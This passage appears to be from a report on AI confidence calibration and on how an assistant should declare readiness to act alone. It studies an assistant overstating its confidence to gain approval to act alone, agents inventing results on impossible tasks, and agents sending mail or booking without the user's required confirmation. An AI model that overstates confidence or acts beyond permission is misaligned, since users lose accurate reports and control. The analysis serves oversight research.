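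Most measurements of confidence concern facts or programming, where the right answer is the same for everybody. Schwager, Münker and colleagues measured confidence about individual preferences in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026). Their models predicted whether a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given between 3 and 72 of that reader's earlier reactions. The researchers used the probabilities a model assigned to "like" and "dislike" as its confidence.

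| Method | Right | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's own past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 8B, untrained for the task | 53.6% | 0.200 |
| Ministral 3 8B, trained on 3,247 other readers | 75.8% | 0.006 |

The untrained model was almost as confident when it was wrong (0.72 on average) as when it was right (0.75). Longer histories made it more accurate but less confident, so an assistant that used rising confidence as its sign of improvement could have missed that improvement. Training on other readers' data fixed both problems in a test on 783 readers the model had never seen, which is good evidence that borrowing from other readers works on average.

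The ECE of 0.006 doesn't show that the confidence is right for any particular reader, because it combines 13,759 predictions, only about 18 per reader. Schwager and colleagues also left out the most active fifth of the site's users. No measurement yet checks calibration user by user, on decisions an assistant makes for that user.

Evidence from the same user's other tasks is risky for a different reason, because an agent can be underconfident about one kind of work and overconfident about another. Late in the household tasks, an agent that Lin and colleagues built on Qwen3.5-9B underestimated its chance of success on individual steps by 31 points and overestimated its chance of completing the whole task by 42. A correction learned from answering single invitations could therefore make the agent's confidence less accurate for arranging whole meetings.

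### Agents' predictions of their own success

The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested on 100 software repairs also estimated their chances before starting, when they could read the code but not run it. The last column shows the Brier score of an agent that simply reported its actual success rate every time:

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Brier score | Score of constant report |
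|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 0.34 | 0.20 |

All three would have done better with the constant report. Their estimates contained some information about which repairs would work (AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64), but their overconfidence outweighed it.

Watching the work in progress helped little. Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, by similar amounts whether or not the repair succeeded. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs in the finished repair reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, this only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, and rescaling the original estimates reduced ECE much further, to 0.01. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on the failed repairs, which would mean they had become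 better at judging their own work, but the sample was too small to establish this.

A confidence figure means little without the success record of the model that produced it. In *Blind Spots*, two models each estimated an 88% chance of success on the same command-line task. GLM-5.2 then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

Models stay somewhat overconfident even after seeing their own failures. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* tested this by offering models nine programming jobs in a row. Each job paid a dollar for success and took away a dollar for failure, and a model could solve about half of the jobs offered to it. Some models, notably Claude Sonnet models, learned to turn down more work and earned more. But after nine offers, every model still predicted success more than half the time. The models' choices were roughly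 sensible given their estimates, so their poor decisions came from overconfidence rather than from how they used those estimates.

### How tools change confidence

An assistant that looks things up may become more confident without becoming equally more accurate. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, a study from January 2026, compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. One answered without tools, one had instructions to use a tool, and one had training in using it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a program for running code for mathematics. The table shows average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong, where lower is better:

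| Question set | Tool | No tool | Instructed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Using search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, while using code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because code produces error messages when something is wrong, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats finding text as finding the answer. This explanation is plausible, but the two tools were used on different kinds of question, so the tool may not be the only cause. Even with code, the model's stated confidence in its wrong answers was nearly 90%.

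A calendar assistant uses two kinds of tool. Searching old emails for a sender's name usually turns up something, relevant or not, while checking for a clash with another meeting gives a definite answer. The assistant's confidence should be checked separately for each kind.

The proposed remedy is to train the model with a reward that depends on its stated confidence q:

- a right answer earns 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)
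- a wrong answer earns −β₂ × q²

β₁ and β₂ are positive constants that set how much calibration matters. A right answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0. A simpler reward, 1 for a right answer minus the squared error in confidence, lacks this separation. With zero confidence, right and wrong answers both earn nothing, so a model can settle for wrong answers that it labels as doubtful. On Natural Questions, the simpler reward reduced the 3B model's ECE from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. The new reward reduced ECE to 0.30 and kept accuracy at 46%. On a set of factual questions from outside the training data, ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19. On AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, it was still 0.52 after training. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, so the effect on much larger models is unknown.

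Those rewards judge a single final answer. The method in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* instead scores the confidence at every step against whether the whole task succeeded. The agent attempts each training task six times, and a program grades the attempts. On simulated household tasks, the method reduced ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12. An assistant can't rehearse our user's meetings six times and have a program grade them, so it would have to learn calibration on other tasks and then check it against her record.

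### Doubts that don't change what the agent does

Good calibration helps only if the agent acts on it. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in simulated conversations where a user's preference was settled, uncertain or recently revised. An earlier survey of people determined which kinds of reply suited each situation. The models replied suitably 83% of the time when the preference was settled, but only 37% of the time when it was uncertain and 48% when it had changed. Their unsuitable replies mostly followed the old preference. When they only had to pick from four ready-made replies, they chose a suitable one more than 80% of the time in all three situations. The study did not measure stated probabilities, but it suggests that a model can recognize a doubtful preference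 and still act on it.

In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in an agent built on GPT-5.5. They gave it 64 command-line tasks that it could not properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of them, but it handed the task back for the right reason, without inventing a result, in only 26. Changing the instructions and software around the model raised the share of correct refusals from 45% to 94% on the tasks used to choose the changes. In a separate trial with customer-service tasks, similar tuning did not improve results on new impossible tasks, and success on new feasible ones fell from 59% to 28%. The meeting assistant's record should therefore show what it did at each level of confidence, as well as how often its predictions were right.

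## Why rewarding independence leads to overstated readiness

Some overconfidence may come from how developers reward an assistant. If the assistant can answer an invitation alone when it reports 95% confidence, but must send the invitation back to the user when it reports 80%, then rewarding it for working alone also rewards it for reporting 95%. Lovén and colleagues proved that a false report can then earn the highest reward, even when the assistant also loses points for inaccurate confidence.

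### What the assistant gains by overstating

A scoring rule scores a forecaster on the probability it states and what then happens. The rule is *strictly proper* if the forecaster's expected score is highest only when it reports its true belief. The Brier score, treated as a penalty, has this property. Suppose the assistant is right about an invitation with probability 0.80. If it reports 0.80, its expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16. If it reports 0.95, its expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95², or 0.1825. The difference is 0.0225, the square of the 0.15 overstatement. Because the extra penalty grows with the square of the overstatement, small overstatements lose very few points.

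Lovén and colleagues add a reward for autonomy:

payoff = −w_C × (r − p)² + w_A × q(r) × R

Here p is the true probability of success, r is the reported probability, and q(r) is the chance that a report of r wins approval to act alone. R is the value of the task, from 0 to 1. The weight w_C sets how much accurate confidence matters, and w_A sets how much autonomy matters. The formula leaves out the part of the Brier penalty that does not depend on r.

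Suppose the assistant may act alone only if it reports at least r_min, and p is below that. An honest report then has a payoff of zero. The best dishonest report is exactly r_min, since going higher adds to the penalty and gains nothing. Its payoff is w_A × R − w_C × (r_min − p)², so the assistant does better by overstating when

w_A × R > w_C × (r_min − p)²

With p at 0.80, a threshold of 0.95 and R at 1, overstating pays once w_A is more than 0.0225 times w_C. Autonomy needs only about one forty-fourth of the weight that accuracy has. Larger weights draw in much worse answers:

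| Weight on autonomy relative to accuracy | Assistant claims 0.95 when its true probability is above |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| 0.0225 | 0.80 |
| 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 |

An assistant that is right more than 95% of the time has no reason to overstate its readiness, so the false reports all come from assistants at or below 95%, the cases that the threshold was meant to stop.

A gradual approval rule doesn't solve the problem. If the chance of approval equals the reported confidence and autonomy has a relative weight of 0.1, the assistant's best report is 5 percentage points above its true confidence, except near 100%. The user could subtract the 5 points, but an assistant with a 50% chance of being right would still act alone about half the time. The user wants it never to act alone in such cases, which requires a steep approval rule.

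### Helpfulness, accuracy and independence

Lovén and colleagues call their main result the behavioral credibility trilemma. If the most helpful action on some tasks has a chance of success below the approval threshold, an assistant can't always choose the most helpful action, report its true chance of success and act without asking. This is because, on such a task, an assistant that chooses the most helpful action and reports honestly will report a chance below the threshold and won't get approval.

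Suppose a client's invitation clashes with a board meeting. The most helpful action is to offer the client another time, and the assistant has an 80% chance of choosing one that suits our user. With a threshold of 95%, it can give up any one of the three goals:

- It asks permission, reporting 80% and leaving the invitation to her.
- It overstates, reporting 95% and sending the new time.
- It chooses something easy, such as a note saying that she will reply soon, which it can honestly call 99% safe.

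The easy option is hard to spot in a record of results because the assistant never needs help and its confidence is accurate, even though the user still has to find a time for the client.

The theorem requires confidence to be accurate in each case, not only on average. Even so, the conflict disappears if the assistant is reliable enough at everything it is allowed to do, which narrow operating conditions can make possible. If the conditions exclude clients' invitations and the assistant is right at least 95% of the time on the rest, it can be helpful, honest and independent within those conditions. Somebody still has to establish that 95%, and an assistant that gains from wider conditions shouldn't be the only source of the estimate.

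An assistant can learn to overstate its readiness without planning to deceive anyone. If answers with confidence just above the threshold earn more reward, training makes them more common, whether or not the system represents its true chances anywhere. Lovén and colleagues show that, under the Brier score and certain assumptions about how reports vary, a training step starting from perfect calibration raises the average report. But when the threshold is sharp, a slight overstatement loses points without winning approval, so a learner that tries only small changes can stay honest. It would find the reward for overstating only by trying a report far above the truth.

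The model also assumes that the agent knows its true chance of success. *Nudgeability* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Its experiments inserted a sentence of confidence or doubt into a language model's reasoning before it chose between answering and delegating. Across 18 combinations of model and task, delegation rates under the two kinds of sentence differed by a median of 20.6 percentage points. But whether a model changed its decision on a problem had little to do with whether it could solve that problem unaided. An agent like this can overstate its readiness simply because it doesn't know its chance of success, and fixing the rewards would not correct that error.

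### How long it takes to catch an overstatement

The obvious check is to compare stated confidence with the success rate. Lovén and colleagues give a number of decisions that is always enough:

decisions = 2 × ln(1/e) ÷ Δ²

Δ is the size of the overstatement, and e is the permitted chance of each kind of mistake, accusing an honest assistant or clearing one that overstates. For a 10-point overstatement and 5% error rates, the answer is about 600 invitations, or fifteen months' worth for our user. For 5 points, it is about 2,400. The paper also proves that, away from 0% and 100%, no test can avoid this growth in proportion to 1/Δ².

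The formula gives more decisions than the user needs, particularly at high success rates. For an assistant that reports 95% and is right 80% of the time, it gives 266 decisions, but an exact binomial calculation shows that 50 are enough if they are independent. The user concludes that the assistant overstates its success rate if at least six of the 50 are wrong. An honest assistant would fail this test about 4% of the time, and the overstating one would pass it about 5% of the time.

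However, she usually won't have 50 overstated reports grouped together. Suppose the true chance is 80% for one in five of the reports at 95%, and the others are accurate. The overall success rate is then 92%, and she would need about 700 decisions to detect the 3-point gap. If the overstated reports are the ones about clients' invitations, keeping a separate record for those would reveal the problem much sooner.

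### Evidence from experiments

Lovén and colleagues tested the theory on 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. The model Qwen2.5-7B answered each question 32 times in each of five runs. They calculated each answer's confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, because its stated confidence was useless. In an earlier trial, 93% of the selected answers claimed 100% confidence. A program then picked one answer from each group, using a payoff that combined the Brier score with a bonus for confidence above a threshold. Varying the group size, the bonus, the threshold and the random seed gave 540 configurations.

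Without the bonus, picking the best of 32 answers halved the Brier score compared with taking a single answer. With a bonus weighted four times as heavily as accuracy, the score was 41% worse than with no bonus. When the threshold was 0.7, the program's choices also clustered just above it. On questions that the model normally got right less than 70% of the time, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% both without selection and with random selection. The payoff therefore caused the clustering. All five of the study's predictions also held with Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B, although the trend towards greater overstatement with a larger bonus was weaker.

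Lovén and colleagues warn that their largest effect size, 5.35 standard deviations, is exaggerated because it counts every answer separately instead of averaging by question. This effect size compares overstatement on hard and easier questions. Random picking produced an even larger difference of 6.47, so the comparison mostly reflects the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard questions. The pile-up is better evidence for the theory. But the experiment didn't train a model. The program had the right answers and applied the bonus directly, so the results show that the arithmetic works on real model outputs, but not how strongly ordinary training would have the same effect.

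*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested a language model's own choices. In the game, a user either does a task herself or pays an agent a smaller amount to try it. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails, and only its reputation restrains it. The user sees how well the agent does only when she delegates.

Honest reporting can't be a stable outcome of this game. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would treat a failure after a high report as bad luck. Bluffing then wouldn't hurt the agent's reputation, so the agent would bluff. Under some conditions, the agent can also gain by understating its confidence, because it can't reveal its weakness by failing a task it never receives.

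Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, so ignorance can't explain the overstatement. On real tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy, the incentive also made its calibration worse. Arghal and colleagues calculate that this reporting eliminates 68% of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71% comes from information missing from the reports, which even a user who understands the agent's motives can't recover.

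### Adjusting the threshold or the reward

A user who knows the incentive can allow for it. If she wants the assistant to act whenever its true chance is at least p_min, Lovén and colleagues show that she should set the threshold at

p_min + √(w_A × R ÷ w_C)

With a relative weight of 0.0225 and a true requirement of 80%, this gives an approval threshold of 95%. Every assistant between 80% and 95% then reports 95% and gets approval, while those below 80% do better by reporting honestly. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) extends the idea to all strictly proper scoring rules.

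The method has a limit because nobody can report more than 100%. If the user truly needs 95%, the same weight would require a threshold of 110%. A threshold of 100% is high enough only if the relative weight is at most 0.05², or 0.0025. The user also has to know the weights, and the task's value has to be the same in every case. Even when the method lets through the right cases, the reported figures are false. This makes it a poor fit for a readiness declaration, because the user relies on the stated error rate.

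The developer can restore honest figures by taking away what the assistant gains from approval. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a banquet hall if rain is likely, and whose weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can pay the forecaster so that the payment and the private gain together act as a proper scoring rule. For the assistant, the developer would subtract w_A × R from the reward whenever a report wins approval. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that in their model every arrangement that makes honest reporting the assistant's best choice has this form.

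Boutilier's method requires the developer to know how much the assistant gains, but a rough estimate still helps. If the subtraction removes nine tenths of an incentive of 0.0225, it leaves 0.00225, which reduces the largest overstatement worth making from 15 points to just under 5.

### Commitments and separate estimators

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies that change who decides or who reports. Under a binding commitment, the user fixes in advance which actions the assistant may take alone, and the assistant hands over everything else. Some of these limits are easy to enforce. For example, a program can check whether the sender is a client and block the reply, however confident the assistant is. But the full remedy also assumes that something forces the assistant to report honestly in the remaining cases, and their detection result shows how long dishonest reporting can go unnoticed.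 The person who receives the difficult cases must also handle them well.

In role separation, one model chooses the answer and a separate critic estimates the chance that it is right. The threshold applies to the critic's estimate. Because the developer rewards the critic only for accuracy, not for approval, the critic earns the most reward by giving its honest estimate.

The critic needs access to as much information about the case as the model it evaluates, and its errors matter more than a calibration score suggests. A critic that is typically off by 5 percentage points adds only about 0.0025 to the Brier score, but it may approve an answer with a 91% chance of being right because it rates that chance at 96%. Lovén and colleagues note that the share of cases on the wrong side of the threshold grows in proportion to the critic's error, while the loss of calibration grows only with the square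 of that error. A company could also bring back the incentive to overstate readiness by keeping whichever critic led users to delegate most.

### Lessons from paying forecasters

Economists found a related problem when they tried to pay experts for forecasts that guide decisions. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that if a decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule can make honesty strictly the best policy for the expert, because the decision-maker sees the result of only the action taken.

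*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3, and she earns points for improving the forecast of whichever project goes ahead. If she reports honestly, the company picks wind, and she scores zero because she hasn't changed that forecast. If she instead claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company picks solar, and her correction to the solar forecast earns her an expected 2/9 of a point.

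Honest reporting becomes the best strategy again if every action has some chance of being chosen and the company divides each score by that chance. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one exam question. If any question might be graded and the rarely graded ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect them. For our user, full randomization would mean sometimes letting the assistant act when it expects to be wrong, which she would be unlikely to accept. Lovén and colleagues add that this fix isn't available when the agent values approval itself, because it relies on Chen and colleagues' assumption that the experts don't care which action the company takes.

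A calendar assistant can avoid part of this problem. When it leaves an invitation for the user to answer, a program can still compare her answer with the prediction the assistant recorded beforehand. The developer can therefore score low-confidence reports as well as high-confidence ones.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying an expert in shares of the decision-maker's results. They prove that a payment scheme encouraging good recommendations can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and what its expected value is. In the earlier example, a question takes the user one minute and a wrong answer loses her 20. If the assistant's reward is a share of the time she saves, it does better by asking when it is 80% confident, because acting would lose her an expected four minutes. At 97%, acting would lose her an expected 0.6 minutes, so it does better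 by acting. This reward aligns the assistant's interests with hers, but the developer has to measure the harm from a wrong answer, including the harm she never reports.

Another possibility is to have forecasters compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that if two or more forecasters gain points only at each other's expense, a suitable decision rule can make honesty strictly best while the decision-maker still takes the best action. The user could also ignore the AI's stated confidence when she decides how much freedom to grant it. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests a policy that bases an AI's authority on accumulated evidence. When the AI's reported confidence changed but the evidence did not, its authority stayed practically the same. Ignoring stated confidence removes the reward for overstating it, but the user also loses the warning that an honest low figure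 would give her about an unusual invitation.

### How far a commercial assistant fits

The trilemma applies when a developer rewards an assistant for both accurate confidence and independent action, and the assistant must report high confidence to act alone. Lovén and colleagues point out that common methods of training on human preferences don't score the accuracy of stated confidence. This makes w_C zero in the formula, so if people prefer confident answers, nothing in the reward limits overstatement. The overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured in coding agents is therefore not evidence for the trilemma, and may have nothing to do with a reward for autonomy. Adding an accuracy score would reduce the overstatement but wouldn't eliminate it while the reward for independence remained.

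Arghal and colleagues' game is closer to a product that charges for each task it takes on than to one with a flat monthly fee. Under a flat fee, the company earns nothing directly when the user delegates one more invitation, and she may cancel if the AI snubs a client. The company's own targets can still create an incentive to overstate readiness, for example if it selects new versions by the share of tasks they finish without asking. The user can't see those targets from her calendar, but she can ask the company whether it rewards the model for finishing without help, and whether that same model produces the confidence figure.

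## What the assistant should tell the user

Even an honest declaration can lead the user to the wrong conclusion. After reading it, she should be able to predict which invitations the assistant will answer well and which badly. For example, the assistant described earlier moves all Friday afternoon meetings, including those with clients, because it doesn't look at the list of attendees. Only some forms of declaration would help the user discover this before it affects a client.

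### Percentages and lists of weak cases

A percentage is short, but it doesn't show where the mistakes fall. People also don't fully adjust their expectations to match it. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails and was right only half the time. People who saw a gauge showing 50% still expected it to be right about 68% of the time, compared with 79% for people who saw introductions without the gauge.

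In a second experiment, 325 people handled 20 emails using one of two versions of an assistant that highlighted meeting requests. Each version was right on ten emails. Users rated the version 71% accurate on average when its mistakes were mostly highlights of things that weren't requests, and 57% when its mistakes were mostly missed requests. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that people could ignore a false highlight but had to schedule a missed meeting by hand. An assistant that declares it is ready should therefore give the user separate counts of its wrong acceptances and wrong refusals.

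A list of the assistant's weak cases shows the user where to expect mistakes. For *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some had an AI they believed was 90% accurate, and some had the same AI with a warning on the ten of thirty items where it did badly. A warning might be that the AI confuses two species 80% of the time.

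People with the AI and the warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone in two of the three tasks. People with the AI but no warnings were not significantly more accurate than people working alone, although the direct difference between having warnings and not having them wasn't significant overall. The warnings clearly helped people identify two similar woodpeckers. Without them, people accepted the AI's wrong answers and did worse than people with no AI. In the fake-review task, the warnings didn't help with the reviews they covered, probably because people had no better way of judging those reviews. Our user knows how to answer a client, so her situation is closer to the woodpecker case.

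A list of weaknesses can include only those that somebody has found. A breakdown by day would show two mistakes in 20 on Friday afternoons, but not that both involved clients. It would help if the declaration also listed the data the assistant uses. Google PAIR points out in its design guide that people who know what data a system uses can notice when they have important information that it lacks. If the declaration lists the day, hour, length and sender, the user has a fair chance of noticing that the attendees are missing.

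### Examples and past cases

The assistant could also show what it would have done with some past invitations. Kocielnik and colleagues tried this by showing people four sample sentences and the program's decision on each. People who saw these examples rated their own understanding at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for those who didn't. The experiment didn't test whether they could predict the program's mistakes.

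The choice of examples matters, since ten random invitations would mostly be routine. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing the situations where the robot's choice matters most by its own estimates. A situation qualifies if

value of the best action − average value of all actions > threshold

Suppose the assistant values accepting a client's invitation at 15 points and the other two answers at 0. The average is 5, so the best answer is 10 points above it. For a status meeting where the three answers are worth 2, 1 and 0, the difference is only 1 point, so the assistant would show the client's invitation.

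Huang and colleagues tested this on 60 people with two programs that drove a simulated car. The programs crashed about equally often, but the one with less training failed in a few simple traffic situations. Each person saw both programs either in ten critical situations, in a set of random situations, or for a minute of driving. Only the people who had seen critical situations were significantly more willing to take control from the worse program. They were also less inclined to take control in general, so the examples also helped them trust the programs.

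In an earlier experiment with 72 people and the video game Pong, seeing the program make a wrong move greatly reduced people's trust, but leaving an important situation out of the examples did not significantly reduce it. An assistant that can't see attendees gives client meetings and internal meetings the same value, so it has no basis for picking out client meetings as examples. The user should therefore be able to choose some examples herself. If she tries a recent Friday meeting with a client, she will see that the assistant would have moved it.

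The assistant can explain a single answer by citing similar past cases, such as "I would move this meeting because you moved these three." In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people saw examples like these while guessing whether somebody earned more than $50,000, and were advised to consider how that person resembled the examples and how they differed. The differences would help our user most, since she might notice that none of the three earlier meetings involved a client. But past cases can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Cabrera and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether it was right or wrong. Past cases also don't show how often the assistant's answers are right.

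The assistant's questions also give the user an impression of its abilities, which can be wrong. *Here's What I've Learned* describes a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. If it asks the user to choose between a low path that ends at the stack and a high path that doesn't, she will think it is also confused about where to stack them. If both paths end at the stack, she can see that it already knows where the dishes go. When robots chose questions to show what they knew as well as to gather information, they learned as quickly as robots that asked only for information, and people understood better what the robots had learned. In a case study in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people also gave robots higher ratings for learning and trust when the robots communicated explicitly.

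### Showing what it cannot do

When the assistant hands an invitation back, the user needs to know what it was trying to do and why it couldn't. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, programmed a simulated robot to show both through movement. If a cup was too heavy, the robot kept its hand on the cup and raised its elbow, as if lifting. In a test with 120 people and five tasks, 95% of people picked out the robot's goal from four possibilities when it used these expressive movements, compared with 60% when it simply repeated its failed attempt. With the expressive movements, people also identified the cause more accurately, trusted the robot more and were more willing to work with it again.

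An office assistant can tell the user what it doesn't know. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of whether robots recognize requests they can't carry out, includes examples of good replies. When a person asks for her favourite snack, the robot should say it doesn't know which snack that is and ask her. A calendar assistant could likewise write, "I can't tell whether this person is a client." This is more useful than "low confidence" because the user can supply the missing fact.

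### Previews and approval

A preview lists the actions the assistant is about to take. It is the most concrete form of declaration, but it covers only the next few actions, and the user has to read it each time.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, a study from July 2026, had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. The students rated each task from 1 to 5:

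| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it first, and all 20 students objected. One of them had told it to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a review. The researchers had classed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, but it drew the least demand for approval, because the agent only gave advice and the student still had to submit the file. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't explain the demand for approval. They think it matters more that the email couldn't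 be recalled and went to another person.

The email also got the lowest success rating, which may explain some of the loss of trust. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and the agent didn't show a preview, which was bound to provoke complaints. Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews, but the study didn't test whether previews would help them catch mistakes. Still, answering an invitation is much more like sending an email than giving advice, so our user will probably want to approve at least some answers.

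A user may feel more in control if she doesn't have to approve everything. In an experiment reported in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025), an agent took part in a simulated group chat on behalf of each of 450 people. The agent asked for approval of every message, asked only when another model detected sensitive information, or never asked. People felt more in control when it asked only about sensitive information than when they approved every message.

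They were also somewhat better at noticing that the agent had revealed something private. When the agent asked at risky moments, 68% of people noticed, compared with 62% when it always asked and 58% when it never asked. These figures appear to come from groups of about 50 people, so the gap between 68% and 62% is about three people and could easily be chance. The detector also missed about 16% of the messages that contained sensitive information.

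Once the user has chosen how much the assistant may do alone, the assistant has to keep to that choice. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, September 2026) distinguishes between preparing work, suggesting it and carrying it out. In its study, 30 people read scenarios that included week-long records of an agent's behaviour. In one, a user tells the agent always to get her confirmation before it books a study session. The agent asks her on day 2, but on day 4 it makes a good booking without asking.

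After a change like this, people's trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale, and it rose by only 1.27 points when an agent went back to respecting the user's wishes. They were judging a written story, so the size of the effect may differ in daily use. But the result fits the students' complaints about the email and suggests that a correct action can reduce trust if the user hadn't permitted it. Guessing what the user permits is also unreliable. In simulations, even the best model tested, Claude Opus 5, chose the level of independence the user wanted only 52% of the time.

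### Offers, careless approval and unannounced changes

An assistant that keeps offering to take over may get permission because the user is tired of the question. Cabrera and colleagues warn that people start to ignore messages they see constantly. Pochampally and colleagues cite research in which people felt more in control when they started the delegation themselves, while offers from the software could provoke resistance. The assistant should make the offer once and repeat it only when it has substantial new evidence, such as 50 more answers to compare. The user should also be able to look up the assistant's record and start the handover herself.

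The timing of the offer also matters. In Oh and colleagues' study, people accepted correct help that competed with their current work only 26.7% of the time, but accepted help prepared overnight 97.8% of the time, even though it needed correcting in the morning. Although the study concerned finished work rather than offers to take over, it is a good reason not to interrupt a busy user with a declaration.

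Previews protect her only if she reads them. If she approves forty answers in a minute, the assistant shouldn't count them as forty agreements, because she can't have considered each one. The assistant would make better use of her attention by listing the unusual invitations first and noting what is unusual about them.

The assistant should also tell the user when its behaviour changes. Users of Electric Elves found it unsettling when their agents changed their behaviour without warning, even when the new behaviour was better. An unannounced improvement can also cause practical problems. If the assistant has always left Friday afternoon invitations to the user and starts answering them without telling her, she may wait for one that it has already answered. Cabrera and colleagues recommend giving users a new description of the system's strengths and weaknesses with each update, so that they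 don't keep relying on the old one.

### A sample declaration

The reasons for the sentences below come from separate studies, none of which tested the whole declaration. The assistant in this example has learned to look at the attendee list.

| Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|
| "I can now answer invitations to internal meetings of up to an hour from colleagues you have met before." | The user can tell which invitations she will no longer have to answer. |
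| "I would accept meetings or propose another time on my own, but show you every refusal before I send it." | People want different amounts of control over different actions, and a wrong refusal is hard to notice later. |
| "I leave Friday afternoons to you because I often got them wrong." | This names a weak case and what will happen to it. |
| "Of the last 200 answers I would have sent, you disagreed with six: I accepted four meetings that you declined and moved two that you accepted." | Counts show how much evidence there is, and some kinds of mistake bother her more than others. The 200 must date from after the Friday exclusion, or leaving out known mistakes would make the record look too good. |
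| "Expect about 3 wrong answers in 100, and possibly as many as 6." | Six mistakes in 200 rule out error rates above about 6%, at 95% certainty. |
| "I use the day, time, length, sender and attendee list, but I don't know what you arrange by phone." | She may notice that something important is missing. |
| "Here are my answers to three invitations where a mistake would matter most. You can also try others." | Critical examples reveal wrong choices, and her own examples can reveal gaps that the assistant doesn't know about. |
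| "If I'm unsure, I'll leave the invitation in your inbox and explain what I don't know, probably about twice a month." | She learns how much work remains and can supply the missing fact. |
| "I'll start only if you press Start. If you decline, I won't offer again until I have 50 more answers to compare." | Silence doesn't count as permission, and she won't face the same offer every week. |
| "I'll ask you before I take on any other kind of invitation." | An unannounced change can reduce her trust even if the answers are right. |

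By the earlier calculation, an assistant whose mistakes each lose the user 20 minutes saves her time only if its error rate is below 5 in 100. Given these figures, the true rate could be above or below that, so she might reasonably accept the offer or wait for more evidence.

The declaration is also too long to show all at once. People in Kocielnik and colleagues' second experiment looked at the introductory material for about 15 seconds on average, enough time to read perhaps 60 words. The first screen should therefore contain only the task, the expected error rate, the Friday exclusion and the Start button, with everything else one click away.

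## Testing a readiness claim

Before our user presses Start, somebody other than the assistant should check its claim to be ready. In order of increasing risk, a tester can replay old invitations, have the assistant silently predict her answers, let it suggest answers for her approval, or give it a trial period limited to actions she can undo. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar stages for agents that analyse satellite images after disasters, and an agent moves up only when it passes its current stage.

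### Replaying past cases

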